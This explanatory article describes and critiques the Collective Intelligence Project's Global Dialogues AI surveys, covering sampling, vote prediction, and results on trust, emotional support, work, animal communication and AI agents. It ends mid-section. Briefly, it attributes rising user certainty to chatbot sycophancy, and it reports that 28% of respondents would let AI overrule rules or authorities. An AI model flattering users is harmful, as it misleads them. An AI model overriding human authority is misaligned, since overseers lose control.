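# The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues: recurring international surveys on AI

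## From one-off assemblies to a survey every two months (2023 to early 2025)

Global Dialogues is a series of international surveys on artificial intelligence. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to steer new technology, has run it since 2024. Each round surveys about 1,000 people in some 50 to 70 countries on how they use AI, whom they trust, and what future they want. Part of each round is an ordinary questionnaire. In the rest, unlike in most opinion polls, participants write answers in their own words and vote on each other's answers.

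Divya Siddarth, a political economist, founded CIP with Saffron Huang and is its executive director. Zarinah Agnew, a neuroscientist, directs its research. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, joined as a senior research fellow in May 2024. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), a recorded panel hosted by OpenAI, Siddarth described two aims: democratic control over how companies build AI, and better democracy with the help of AI. CIP has ties to the AI industry. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, names Google.org among its funders and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research among its partners.

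Before the series, CIP ran single exercises that it called alignment assemblies. In 2023 and 2024 it collected public views on AI for "committed audiences", its term for organisations that promise to take the public's answers into account in their decisions. OpenAI was the first company to take part. In one early exercise people named more than 100 risks of AI, most often overreliance on systems that nobody understands. Members of the public also helped CIP and Anthropic write a constitution, the list of principles on which a company trains its model, and Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the result, as the newsletter AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid* recounts. CIP also staffed two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, one on societal impacts and one on AI and democracy.

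An assembly of this sort answers one set of questions once, usually in one country. The launch page for the new series, Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, argued that companies were about to make decisions that would affect the whole world, such as when to release a model and which principles it should follow, and that a small fraction of the people affected would make them by default. CIP needed a cheap way to put such questions to people around the world repeatedly. The annual review, Collective Intelligence Project's *2024*, estimated that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global citizens' assembly more than $10 million, and that CIP's own first pilot cost 10 to 100 times less. An earlier trial makes that credible. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the same online platform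 to draft guidelines for AI assistants with more than 1,500 Americans, for around $10,000 per set of guidelines.

Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options for global deliberation, including an independent global assembly and a series of local dialogues around the world. CIP's approach is closest to the one the report calls a technology-enabled collective intelligence process. It reaches more people and can be repeated more often than an assembly, but participants spend much less time together.

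On the launch page, CIP promised to repeat some questions in every round so that it could track opinion over time. Other questions would describe a specific scenario and ask what an AI system or a government should do. Outside organisations could add their own questions or work with CIP on a whole round about one topic, as several later did. CIP also promised to make the data open. It publishes the dataset online, and more than 500 people entered a 2025 competition to build something from it, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues Challenge*.

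Each round surveys a separate sample, and CIP deferred panels, which question the same people again, to 2026. A shift between two rounds can therefore mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered, which limits how well the surveys can track opinion. Even two perfect random samples of 1,000 people can by chance differ by about four percentage points.

### The first two rounds and the Paris launch

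In the first pilot, held in 2024, 1,200 people in 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages. This was probably the round that CIP now numbers GD1, for which Hadfield and Konya's *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) lists 1,280 participants in about 60 countries. A catalogue entry for the project's website, *Global Dialogues on AI* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2025), describes a first dialogue about fears, dreams and hopes.

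At least three quarters of the pilot's participants preferred international coordination on AI to each nation going its own way, a preference CIP found across countries. A similar share would give up significant benefits, including advances in health and financial support, to keep any single actor from dominating AI. Opinion was more divided on cultural preservation and pluralism, where the Global North and the Global South differed by more than 15%, though CIP's review does not report the direction of the difference. In written answers, one participant feared that AI would decide whether a child is born, and another thought that both emotional ties to AI and restrictions on them were unfair.

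The two large majorities should be interpreted with caution. Respondents who said they would give up a benefit did not actually have to do so. CIP's summary of the coordination question sets "international coordination" against "national fracturing". If the question used similar wording, it favoured one side in every region, so agreement across countries does not rule out this bias. CIP concluded from the pilot that scenarios helped people weigh trade-offs and that later rounds should use more of them.

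GD2 had 1,105 participants in about 55 countries. CIP's annual reviews don't list a topic or separate results for it. The closest available figures combine the first three rounds, in which about half of the participants used AI daily by choice and 71% felt that it had already made their lives better. GD1 and GD2 both took place before March 2025, the date CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives for GD3.

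In February 2025, Tang publicly announced the series for CIP at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies. CIP describes the launch as the project's transition from a pilot to "global infrastructure". It had first planned to run the survey monthly but settled on every two months. CIP has claimed more participants than its own table shows. *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025, but Hadfield and Konya's figures for all seven rounds from GD1 to GD7 add up to about 7,500. The similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate forum for governments and other stakeholders, which the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025 and which first met in July 2026.

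### How a round works

The fullest description of the steps is *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study written for the website of Prolific, the company that finds the participants. Because of Prolific's involvement, the case study's praise for the result deserves less weight than its account of the procedure.

CIP first picks a topic, such as chatbot personality, and writes the questions, adding demographic and tracking questions. Translators then put the text into seven languages, starting from machine translation and adapting it by hand to local usage. For the first iteration, CIP also ran a trial with 20 people to check the timing, the question order and the link between the two companies' systems.

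Prolific then recruits participants from its pool of people who have signed up to take part in online studies for pay. It groups countries into regions and gives each region a quota equal to its share of the world's population. If 8.5% of the world's population lives in Southeast Asia, for example, 85 of 1,000 places go to people there. Prolific also balances the places by country and sex where the pool is large, but fills them first come, first served from anywhere in the region where the pool is small. While the study is open, staff track how many places have been filled, advertise again where places stay empty, send direct messages, and redistribute the places that remain.

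Quotas fix how many people come from each region, but in regions with few panel members, which countries they come from depends on how quickly people sign up. Redistributing places keeps the total at 1,000 but may distort the regional shares. Everyone in the pool has already joined a paid-survey website, which is one reason the sample is young, urban and online. Hadfield and Konya call the method purposive sampling, meaning that the organisers fill categories they have chosen rather than draw names at random.

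Those who get a place follow a link to Remesh, an online platform for large group conversations, and spend about 30 minutes there. Remesh translates the written answers so that participants can judge answers written in other languages. A round takes one to two weeks from question design to preliminary results. The United Nations has also used the format in diplomacy, running more than 60 sessions since 2020 in Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and elsewhere, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025).

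It is unclear whether the participants are all online together. Banks calls the sessions live, but staff track completions, readvertise empty places and report to CIP twice a week, which suggests that the sessions stay open for days. Konya and colleagues explain that the difference affects what participants see on Remesh. In a live session, people learn after each question how many others agreed with them, and see a selection of representative answers. In an asynchronous session, where people come and go on their own schedule, they see only answers from those who came earlier and don't learn how the group responded.

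### How votes become percentages

A Remesh session consists of messages to read, polls with fixed options, and open questions. Participants type an answer to each open question. The platform then shows them a few answers from other people, and they either vote on whether they agree with an answer or pick the better of two.

Each participant can read only some of the other participants' answers. If 1,000 people each write one answer, there are about a million possible votes, and if each person votes on 20 answers, the platform collects 2% of them. In the American trials, each run of the process produced around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or roughly 20 votes per answer. A percentage based on 20 votes has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points.

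Remesh therefore predicts how each participant would have voted on every answer they did not see. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) says the model combines a language model, which captures what a statement means, with latent factors. These are a few numbers for each person and each statement, which the software adjusts until they reproduce the votes people cast. Two people with similar voting records end up with similar numbers, so the model predicts that they will continue to vote alike.

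An invented example shows the effect. Six people, four under 35 and two over 55, each vote on two of three statements: (A) "Let AI take over routine office work", (B) "A person must always be able to overrule the AI", and (C) "Keep AI out of schools". Brackets mark the votes that the model fills in.

| Participant | Age group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 35 | agree | agree | (disagree) |
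| Bo | under 35 | agree | (agree) | disagree |
| Chidi | under 35 | (agree) | agree | disagree |
| Dewi | under 35 | agree | disagree | (agree) |
| Elif | over 55 | disagree | agree | (disagree) |
| Farid | over 55 | (disagree) | disagree | agree |
| **Agreement, all** | | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| **Agreement, under 35** | | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| **Agreement, over 55** | | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Chidi voted as Ana did on B and as Bo did on C. Ana and Bo both agreed with A, so the model predicts that Chidi would too. Farid wants AI kept out of schools, and the wording of A suggests that he would reject it. Among the votes people cast, A has 75% agreement and B has 60%, because A happened to be shown to three younger people and one older one. When the model's predictions for the missing votes are included, both statements have 67% agreement.

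But every older participant rejects A, while at least half of each age group supports B. To find common ground, Konya and colleagues rank statements by the level of agreement in the segment that agrees least, a rule they call max-min bridging. By that rule, B scores 50% and A scores zero.

The example also shows how prediction errors can distort the results, especially for small groups. The predictions are reportedly 75 to 80% accurate, so at least one of six predicted votes is likely to be wrong. If the wrong one is Farid's vote on A, overall agreement with A rises from 67% to 83%, but agreement among the older participants rises from 0% to 50%. In a sample of 1,000, errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the overall figure. They cancel less well in a segment of 30 people, and not at all if the model regularly predicts that members of a minority share the majority's views. The accuracy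 figure also needs to be compared with a baseline. On a question where 70% of all votes are "agree", a program that always guessed "agree" would be right 70% of the time.

So some of the percentages that CIP publishes are counts, and others are estimates. Poll results count the options people chose, with no model involved. For example, Agnew reports on CIP's blog that 36.3% of 1,023 people had felt that an AI seemed conscious or truly understood them. The series' repeated questions about trust are also polls. The agreement rate for a written statement is an estimate based mostly on predicted votes, and its breakdown by segment is an even less reliable estimate. Some published figures are hard to classify. Agnew prints written answers with notes such as "49 participants agreed", without explaining whether all 49 cast that vote.

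### Judging without discussing

CIP describes this process as deliberation. The launch page says participants "deliberate on key issues", and *How the World Lives with AI* looks back on "seven rounds of deliberation". *Democracy and AI* makes the strongest claim, that the series differs from conventional polls because it brings out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". CIP uses plainer language in less formal settings, telling a blog reader who asked about methods that it had "surveyed 1000 participants". Hadfield, who works for CIP, and Konya, lead author on the Remesh trials, also call it a survey.

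The distinction matters because deliberation supports a bigger claim about public opinion. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* explains that an ordinary poll records what people think now, often without much thought, while a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think under good conditions. Those conditions normally include balanced information and hours of moderated discussion in small groups.

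A Global Dialogues session has some of this. Its scenarios make trade-offs concrete, and reading strangers' answers from other continents and deciding whether to agree takes more thought than ticking a box. Konya and colleagues count the cycle of writing, judging and reflecting as "structured text-based deliberation". But the participants in their study first received teaching material on a single issue, whereas a Global Dialogues round covers many questions in half an hour. In both, participants can vote against a bad argument but cannot answer it, ask what its author meant, or propose a change.

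In the panel that OpenAI recorded, Tang called Global Dialogues an attempt to take what had worked in Taiwan for about 450 people at the same time and scale it to 5,000 across the world. The Taiwanese model was a 2024 alignment assembly on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to represent the population. They met by video in groups of ten, and according to Tang, an idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine. Software showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and cut interruptions short. Tang thinks this worked because people who take extreme positions when polled alone become willing to bargain in a group, offering concessions if others make them too.

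Global Dialogues has no stage at which participants could strike that bargain. In the invented example, a table of ten might have changed statement A to "Let AI take over routine office work, provided the clerks keep their pay", and Elif and Farid might have accepted it. On Remesh, A stays as its author typed it, and the ranking moves on to B. The software is useful for finding agreement that already exists among a thousand people's answers, which a table of ten cannot do. The achievement in Taiwan was producing new agreement, and the Global Dialogues procedure has no way to do that on a larger scale.

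Reading other people's answers might still change minds. CIP could test this by asking the same question before and after the voting, but its reviews of 2024 and 2025 report no such comparison. Without one, there is little reason to think the poll results show anything other than the opinions people already held.

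## What people said about trust, emotional support and work (2025)

CIP took most of the results it publicised in 2025 from the polls, not from predicted votes. GD3 (986 people, March 2025) and GD4 (1,058 people, May 2025) both asked whom people trust, and GD4 was mainly about relationships between humans and AI. GD7, in late 2025, was about AI and mental health. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* explains that GD7 was two surveys. On Remesh, 1,033 people answered questions about public opinion and safeguards, and on another platform 1,055 people filled in psychological questionnaires.

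CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds (GD1 to GD7) under three headings: usage (what people do with AI and how often), trust (how AI compares with other institutions) and perception (whether people expect AI to improve their lives). But several of its main figures each come from a single round of about 1,000 people. The romance figures match GD4, and the certainty figures match GD7.

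### Whom people trust

CIP asked about each institution separately. According to its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated how much they trust AI chatbots, and faith or community leaders, to act in their best interests, and how much they trust AI companies to do what is right. Agnew gives the fullest figures. The distrust figure for faith leaders is derived from the gap that CIP's snapshot reports, and the last column shows the remainder.

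| | Trust | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% | 27.9% |
| Faith and community leaders | 44.2% | about 29% | about 27% |
| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

Elected representatives did worse than any of these, with 28% in GD4. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. The figure for chatbots varies by source, from 55% in the Index to 58% in GD4, which is within sampling error. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives a lower figure of 50% for GD3, GD4 and GD6 combined. If GD4 alone stood at 58%, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%, and a 12-point difference is nearly three times what chance would normally produce. CIP more likely rounded loosely or counted the answers differently.

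In the best-known result of the series, 58% of participants said they trust chatbots. Participants rated chatbots and politicians separately, but CIP's own Index page wrongly states that 58% trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives, and CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) repeats the error. Banks, writing for Prolific, correctly gives two separate shares: 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an article on GD4, gives 58% and 28% and specifies that the question was about acting in people's best interests.

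Finding out how many people trust chatbots more than their representatives requires comparing each person's two answers. The 58% who trust chatbots include people who trust both equally, and leave out people who are neutral about chatbots but distrust their representatives. Since 28% trust their representatives, the published totals show only that at least 30% trust chatbots without trusting their representatives. The number who trust chatbots more could still be close to 58% by coincidence, and anyone could calculate it from CIP's open data. Correcting the error would not change the finding that more people trust chatbots than trust their representatives.

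### Would AI decide better?

CIP also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. The Index puts agreement at 37%. CIP's snapshot reports that slightly more people agreed in each round between March and August 2025, whereas CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about GD6, describes the result as steady.

| Round | Date | Participants | Agree |
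|---|---|---|---|
| GD3 | March 2025 | 986 | between 35% and 41% (inferred) |
| GD4 | May 2025 | 1,058 | 38% |
| GD6 | August 2025 | 1,032 | 38% |
| GD3, GD4 and GD6 combined | | 3,076 | 38% |
| GD9 | 2026 | 1,103 | 36.6% |

If the three rounds together come to 38%, and the other two come to 38% each, the GD3 figure must lie between 35.4% and 40.6%, allowing for rounding. The figure could therefore have risen by at most about three points from GD3 to GD6, from 35.4% to 38.5%. Two separate random samples can differ by about four points by chance, and quota samples from an online panel are less precise than random ones, so there is no evidence of a rise. The Collective Intelligence Project later published a slightly lower figure for GD9, 36.6%, but that difference is also too small to be meaningful.

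### Comparing a chatbot with a politician

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter, calls the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges". Chatbots flatter their users and act as companions and therapists, which elected officials mostly don't. People also choose their chatbot, and it serves one user at a time, while a representative has to weigh that person's interests against everyone else's and may not be someone they voted for. It is easier for a chatbot to score well on "acting in your best interests" because it never has to raise a tax or refuse a building permit.

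CIP asks about both chatbots and politicians because both influence what people decide, however different they are otherwise. If people take advice from chatbots, whoever controls the chatbots gains power over those people, and most participants do not trust the companies that have this control. CIP argues that regulators check single answers for falsehood or harm but say little about influence that builds up over months of conversation. The question about decisions also answers part of the objection, because it is about who would do one specific task better. Even so, people can agree that AI *could* decide better without wanting it to decide. In its article on GD6, CIP says its "intuition" is that people are responding to reliable, responsive service and are not handing over moral authority.

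In its article on emotional support, CIP suggests that this may be one of the most significant transfers of institutional trust in recent history, though it concedes that it is too early to tell. Project Liberty similarly writes that trust is flowing from institutions to digital companions. The 2025 rounds show only that trust in representatives is low and trust in chatbots is high. Showing a transfer would require evidence that trust in representatives fell as trust in chatbots rose, preferably among the same people. Low trust in government also has causes unrelated to chatbots. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in what government does reported high or moderately high trust, against 22% of those who felt they had none.

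The questions about chatbots and AI companies use different standards, so part of the 22-point gap may come from the wording. A chatbot that writes a good job application has acted in its user's best interests, while "doing what is right" is a moral test that many people would hesitate to say any large company passes. Ipsos, a polling company whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), avoids this problem by asking people whether they trust AI not to discriminate against any group, and then asking the same about people.

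### What other surveys found about trust

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports on surveys in Europe and the United States in which the public was wary of AI and trusted the technology executives promoting it even less. Like CIP's respondents, people in these surveys trusted AI more than its makers, but they trusted AI much less than CIP's respondents trusted chatbots.

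The largest study from the same period also found less trust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Melbourne Business School, 2025) reports on an online survey completed by 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, just before GD3. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Some of the difference comes from asking about "AI", which covers face recognition and automated loan decisions as well as chatbots. People may well trust an assistant they use every day more than the technology in general.

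How people say they feel about AI depends heavily on the country and on the answer choices offered. In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries and found more people concerned than excited about AI. In September 2026, by contrast, Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of Americans. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, although many people chose a middle answer when one was offered. In Pew's survey of Americans, 52% were more concerned than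 excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

CIP's regional quotas allot most survey places to Asia and Africa, so its average should be more favorable to AI than those in American polls. It is plausible that most people worldwide who already use chatbots trust them, but the Melbourne result is a reason to expect a lower share among all adults.

### Emotional support and romance

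In GD4, 42.8% of participants said they used AI at least weekly for emotional support or personal issues, including 15% who did so daily. According to the Index, 67% do so at least monthly. With "personal issues" included, the category could cover anything from asking how to handle a quarrel with a landlord to talking to a chatbot every night out of loneliness. In the early rounds that Banks summarises, nearly half of participants used AI for emotional support every week, but 55% were concerned about forming intimate connections with it.

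These figures are too high for the general population, at least in the United States. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polls Americans through AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited from randomly selected households. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that in April 2025, a month before GD4, only 26% of adults used AI at least weekly for any personal activity, and 51% never did. Weekly use reached 37% by November, still below the 43% of CIP's participants who used AI weekly for emotional support alone. People in other countries may use AI more, but CIP's figure describes people who take paid online surveys.

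The 36.3% who had felt that an AI understood them or seemed conscious may have had quite different experiences, because people can feel understood by a chatbot without believing it is conscious. CIP's summaries often leave out the part about feeling understood, and the blog version of the Index, *How the World Lives with AI*, says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. Participants' written explanations suggest that the experience could be modest. One participant, with whom 45 others agreed, wrote that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected".

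Agnew also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. The 1,024 participants most often chose spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity (58.3% would find these at least somewhat convincing), followed by learning and adapting over time (54.3%) and talking about its own goals (49.5%). Statements of empathy came last, at 36.5%. She points out that current models already do most of these things. People who had never had the feeling tended to explain their answer by rejecting the idea outright, whereas people who had felt it tended to describe something that had happened to them.

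On romance, 17% found AI partners acceptable, and 11% would consider a relationship with an AI themselves. According to Agnew, they would consider it if AI became advanced enough, a condition the Index omits. The 11% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people want a relationship with today's chatbots. When Project Liberty reported that 54% accept AI companions for lonely people, it incorrectly described the companions as romantic.

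Americans seem less enthusiastic about humanlike AI. In August 2025, nearly half of the respondents to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) preferred AI that solves technical problems efficiently to AI designed to imitate human conversation and empathy. This suggests that most people don't want AI primarily for company, though it doesn't contradict CIP's results, since someone can prefer an efficient tool and still confide in it.

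### Children and older people

Participants were much stricter about children. The Index reports that 87.4% fear children will become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% want adults to actively discourage this. Yet 80.7% see AI as a valuable educational tool for children. CIP sums this up as participants wanting AI to be a tutor and not a friend. It also found that parents were more likely than people without children to use AI companions themselves (54.5% against 42.2%), and were less strict about children's use. Parents also differ from people without children in age and country, so parenthood may not explain these results.

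Respondents were far less worried about older people than about children. Only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends on the individual. But CIP asked about a lonely older person, so the wording already suggested a benefit. Respondents might have been less severe about children too if CIP had asked about a lonely child instead of children in general.

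CIP also points to large cultural differences. Agreement on how AI affects personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a regional quota gives it about ten participants per round. If one or two of them had answered differently, the percentage would have changed by 10 or 20 points.

### Certainty and delusions

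GD7 asked whether AI makes people more or less certain of beliefs that are important to them, and asked the same about social media.

| | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| After using AI | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| After using social media | 38.5% | 13.9% |

CIP concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The two differed more in how many people they made less certain of their beliefs. Social media did this to nearly three times as many people as AI, which makes sense because strangers on social media argue back.

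Self-reports like these show how people experience AI, which affects how much they will rely on it. They can't show whether anyone's certainty changed, because nobody measured it beforehand, or whether AI was the cause. They also don't separate harmful increases in certainty from beneficial ones, such as when a person looks up whether a vaccine is safe and becomes more certain of a true belief.

The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Researchers tested participants' beliefs about true and false claims on immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then tested them again after they had researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, so some of the certainty that people reported in GD7 may be justified. But the trials do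 not rule out CIP's worry, which is about people who spend months having a chatbot confirm their private beliefs.

The psychological half of GD7 used a standard inventory of delusional ideas to look for such people. Mild forms of these ideas, such as the belief that chance events carry personal messages, are common among healthy people. Those with higher scores were more likely to see AI as something that can sense or perceive them (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). They were also more likely to seek AI's support for beliefs that people around them had dismissed (0.37), and to hide how much they use it from family and therapists (0.42). The first correlation means that one score accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. That is a lot for a survey, but it may be partly an artefact, because some people tend to agree with any unusual statement. The correlations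 also don't show whether chatbots encourage such ideas or attract people who already have them.

In GD7, 13.7% of respondents also said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. Nearly 60% knew of a worrying case when coworkers, acquaintances and online contacts were included. These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because dozens of people can know about a single striking case.

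When CIP asked what a company should do when someone is in crisis, people chose differently for a friend than for themselves. For a friend at risk, 30.1% wanted a human to review the conversation and reach out. For themselves, the most popular choice was a referral to a crisis hotline (38.9%), and 12.9% wanted the company to do nothing, to protect their privacy.

### Work

The Index reports that 55% of participants expect AI to make good jobs harder to find, while 28% expect it to make them easier to find. More participants expect AI to improve their community's well-being (53%) than to harm it (23%). People seem to fear for jobs in particular without thinking AI is bad for society overall.

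CIP presents these results under the claim that people who use AI more fear its economic impact more. The percentages it gives are for all respondents combined, so they don't test the claim. Testing it would require comparing heavy users with light users in the same country and line of work.

The participants who have jobs also use AI at work far more than most workers do. Three quarters said they were expected to use it at least weekly, and 44% daily. Among nearly 50,000 workers in PwC's *What's on workers' minds as organisations adopt AI* (2026), 14% used generative AI daily, and only 54% had used AI in their jobs in the past year. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 67% of employees in 17 countries use AI at work, which is still below CIP's share for weekly use. The pessimism about jobs therefore comes from people who use AI at work unusually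 often, and workers who have never used it might be more or less worried.

Opinion has also changed since then, at least in the United States, where a survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement. The change was largest among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things.

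## Rounds built with partners, and what AI companies did with the answers (mid-2025 onward)

CIP designed Global Dialogues for other organisations to use. Its launch page lists five ways to take part, ranked by commitment. An organisation can add a single question to a round, join a coalition that develops the questions CIP repeats in every round, or plan a whole round with CIP about a topic or decision of its own, as the Windfall Trust later did for a round on AI wealth. It can also build tools or research on the open data, or become a committed audience, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the earlier assemblies.

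CIP planned two rounds in 2025, GD5 and GD6, with outside organisations it calls partners. Only a committed audience promises anything about the answers, and it promises to consider them, not to follow them. CIP does not mention any such promise from the partners in its accounts of the two rounds.

### Animal communication (GD5)

The Earth Species Project (ESP) is a nonprofit that develops AI to decode animal communication, including NatureLM-audio, a model that analyses the sounds of thousands of species. ESP wanted to learn what the public thought of the technology before it became widespread. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?*, 1,057 people in 67 countries took part in the survey, and seven in ten wanted to know what animals are thinking.

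Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* adds that 94% believed animals have their own emotions, 91% that they have language and 63% that they have culture. CIP's summary page gives a single figure of "over 90%" for all three, which overstates the result for culture by almost 30 points.

About 45% of participants called decoding animal communication a good use of technology, about 4% rejected it, and about half took neither side. ESP interprets the results as a mandate to build the technology with humility and care, but little opposition is weaker than a mandate.

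People worried most that humans would use the technology to exploit or harm animals for profit. Almost 85% wanted strict rules for businesses that make money from animals and use AI to interpret them. Fewer supported specific bans: 68% would prohibit deceiving animals for commercial gain, 63% would prohibit threats or inciting violence, and 63% would prohibit commands that override natural instincts for human benefit. The general question mentions profit but not costs such as higher food prices, so support for any actual rule would probably be no higher than 85%. CIP also concludes that people want regulation before companies deploy the technology, though none of its reported results are about timing.

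Answers about animal rights depended heavily on the format of the question. When CIP asked whether an animal should have the right to a representative, such as a lawyer, 42.6% said yes. When it asked people to pick one of three ways to protect animals, 11.8% picked legal rights and representation, while 63.2% picked "ongoing relationships and communication". ESP reports that 60% want animals to take part in human democracy in some capacity. This figure includes both people who would give whales a direct vote and people who would let a human speak for whales in an advisory role.

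CIP draws its boldest conclusion from a single written answer, in which a participant argued that humans barely tolerate other skin colours, let alone other species. In Pakistan 94% agreed, compared with 16% in Canada, and CIP infers that one global policy might be incomprehensible or ineffective in some regions. But the round averaged 16 participants per country, and Canada would have had about five if places had been allocated by population. The agreement rates are also based mostly on predicted votes. With many written answers and 67 countries to compare, some pair of countries will differ widely on an answer by chance. And the answer is about human tolerance, so even a real gap would not show that Pakistanis and Canadians want different rules for AI.

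Comparing larger groups is more informative. Among people optimistic about AI in general, 63% trusted it to interpret animals without distortion, compared with 30% of pessimists. Few participants can have had experience with such a system, so they probably judged it by their opinion of AI as a whole.

### AI agents (GD6)

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, instead of only answering questions. In August 2025, CIP asked just over 1,000 people how much freedom agents should have. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced the round as a close partnership with the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum. In that project, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab works with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle and PayPal to consult the public.

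CIP described situations in which an agent handles money, suggests medical actions or organises a family's logistics. About eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission before acting, even if that makes it slower. This is one of the more reliable results of the series, because the question stated the drawback and most people accepted it. It still can't show how people would behave, since someone who wants an agent to ask first may stop reading the requests after many purchases.

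Other answers also favoured human control, though CIP's summary mentions no trade-off attached to them. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three quarters of participants considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important. Nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders, rather than users or regulators, mainly responsible. Hardly anyone had yet let AI handle their money, so these are expectations about a product most people had never used. According to CIP's review of 2025, however, 28% would let an AI system set aside rules or overrule authorities when it calculates that a different course is better.

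CIP also presents GD6 as a "global map of confidence", in which Asians trust AI companies more and their governments less, while Europeans do the opposite. But CIP puts Asian trust in AI companies at 31.9%, which would be slightly below Agnew's figure of 34.6% for all participants. The two numbers may come from different rounds, but the claim that Asians trust AI companies more needs better support.

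### The same topic at Stanford

Three months after GD6, the Forum held its own consultation, a deliberative poll. Such polls normally survey people before and after the discussions so that organisers can see which opinions changed. Participants in the Forum's poll received the usual balanced information, talked in small groups and could also question experts (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). Stanford ran a similar event on AI wearables for Meta with 319 Americans, in which software helped each group write questions for a panel of competing experts (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

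| | GD6 | Industry-Wide Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Participants | just over 1,000 | 503 |
| Countries | about 60 | United States and India |
| Sample | regional quotas from a paid online panel | nationally representative samples |
| Information | scenarios within the survey | briefing materials and expert panels |
| Exchange | votes on written answers | small-group discussion |

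Participants in the Forum supported agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

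Both exercises found that people want an agent to ask before it acts. GD6 shows that this preference extends well beyond two countries. The Forum shows that a right of approval makes people willing to delegate more, which GD6 could not show. The two results are not fully independent, because CIP developed its questions with the Forum and then helped check the Forum's briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

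It is less clear how much GD6 contributed to the Forum. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised that the Forum would incorporate insights from Global Dialogues. In its later account of the results, the lab credits CIP with vetting materials but doesn't mention the survey.

### Can a model predict what a group will answer?

CIP's most direct technical use of the survey answers is a test for "digital twins", AI models that stand in for real people or groups. A government might ask such a model how rural voters would react to a climate policy instead of asking the voters. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* (CIP, December 2025) sets out a three-step check of whether a model accurately represents the people it stands in for.

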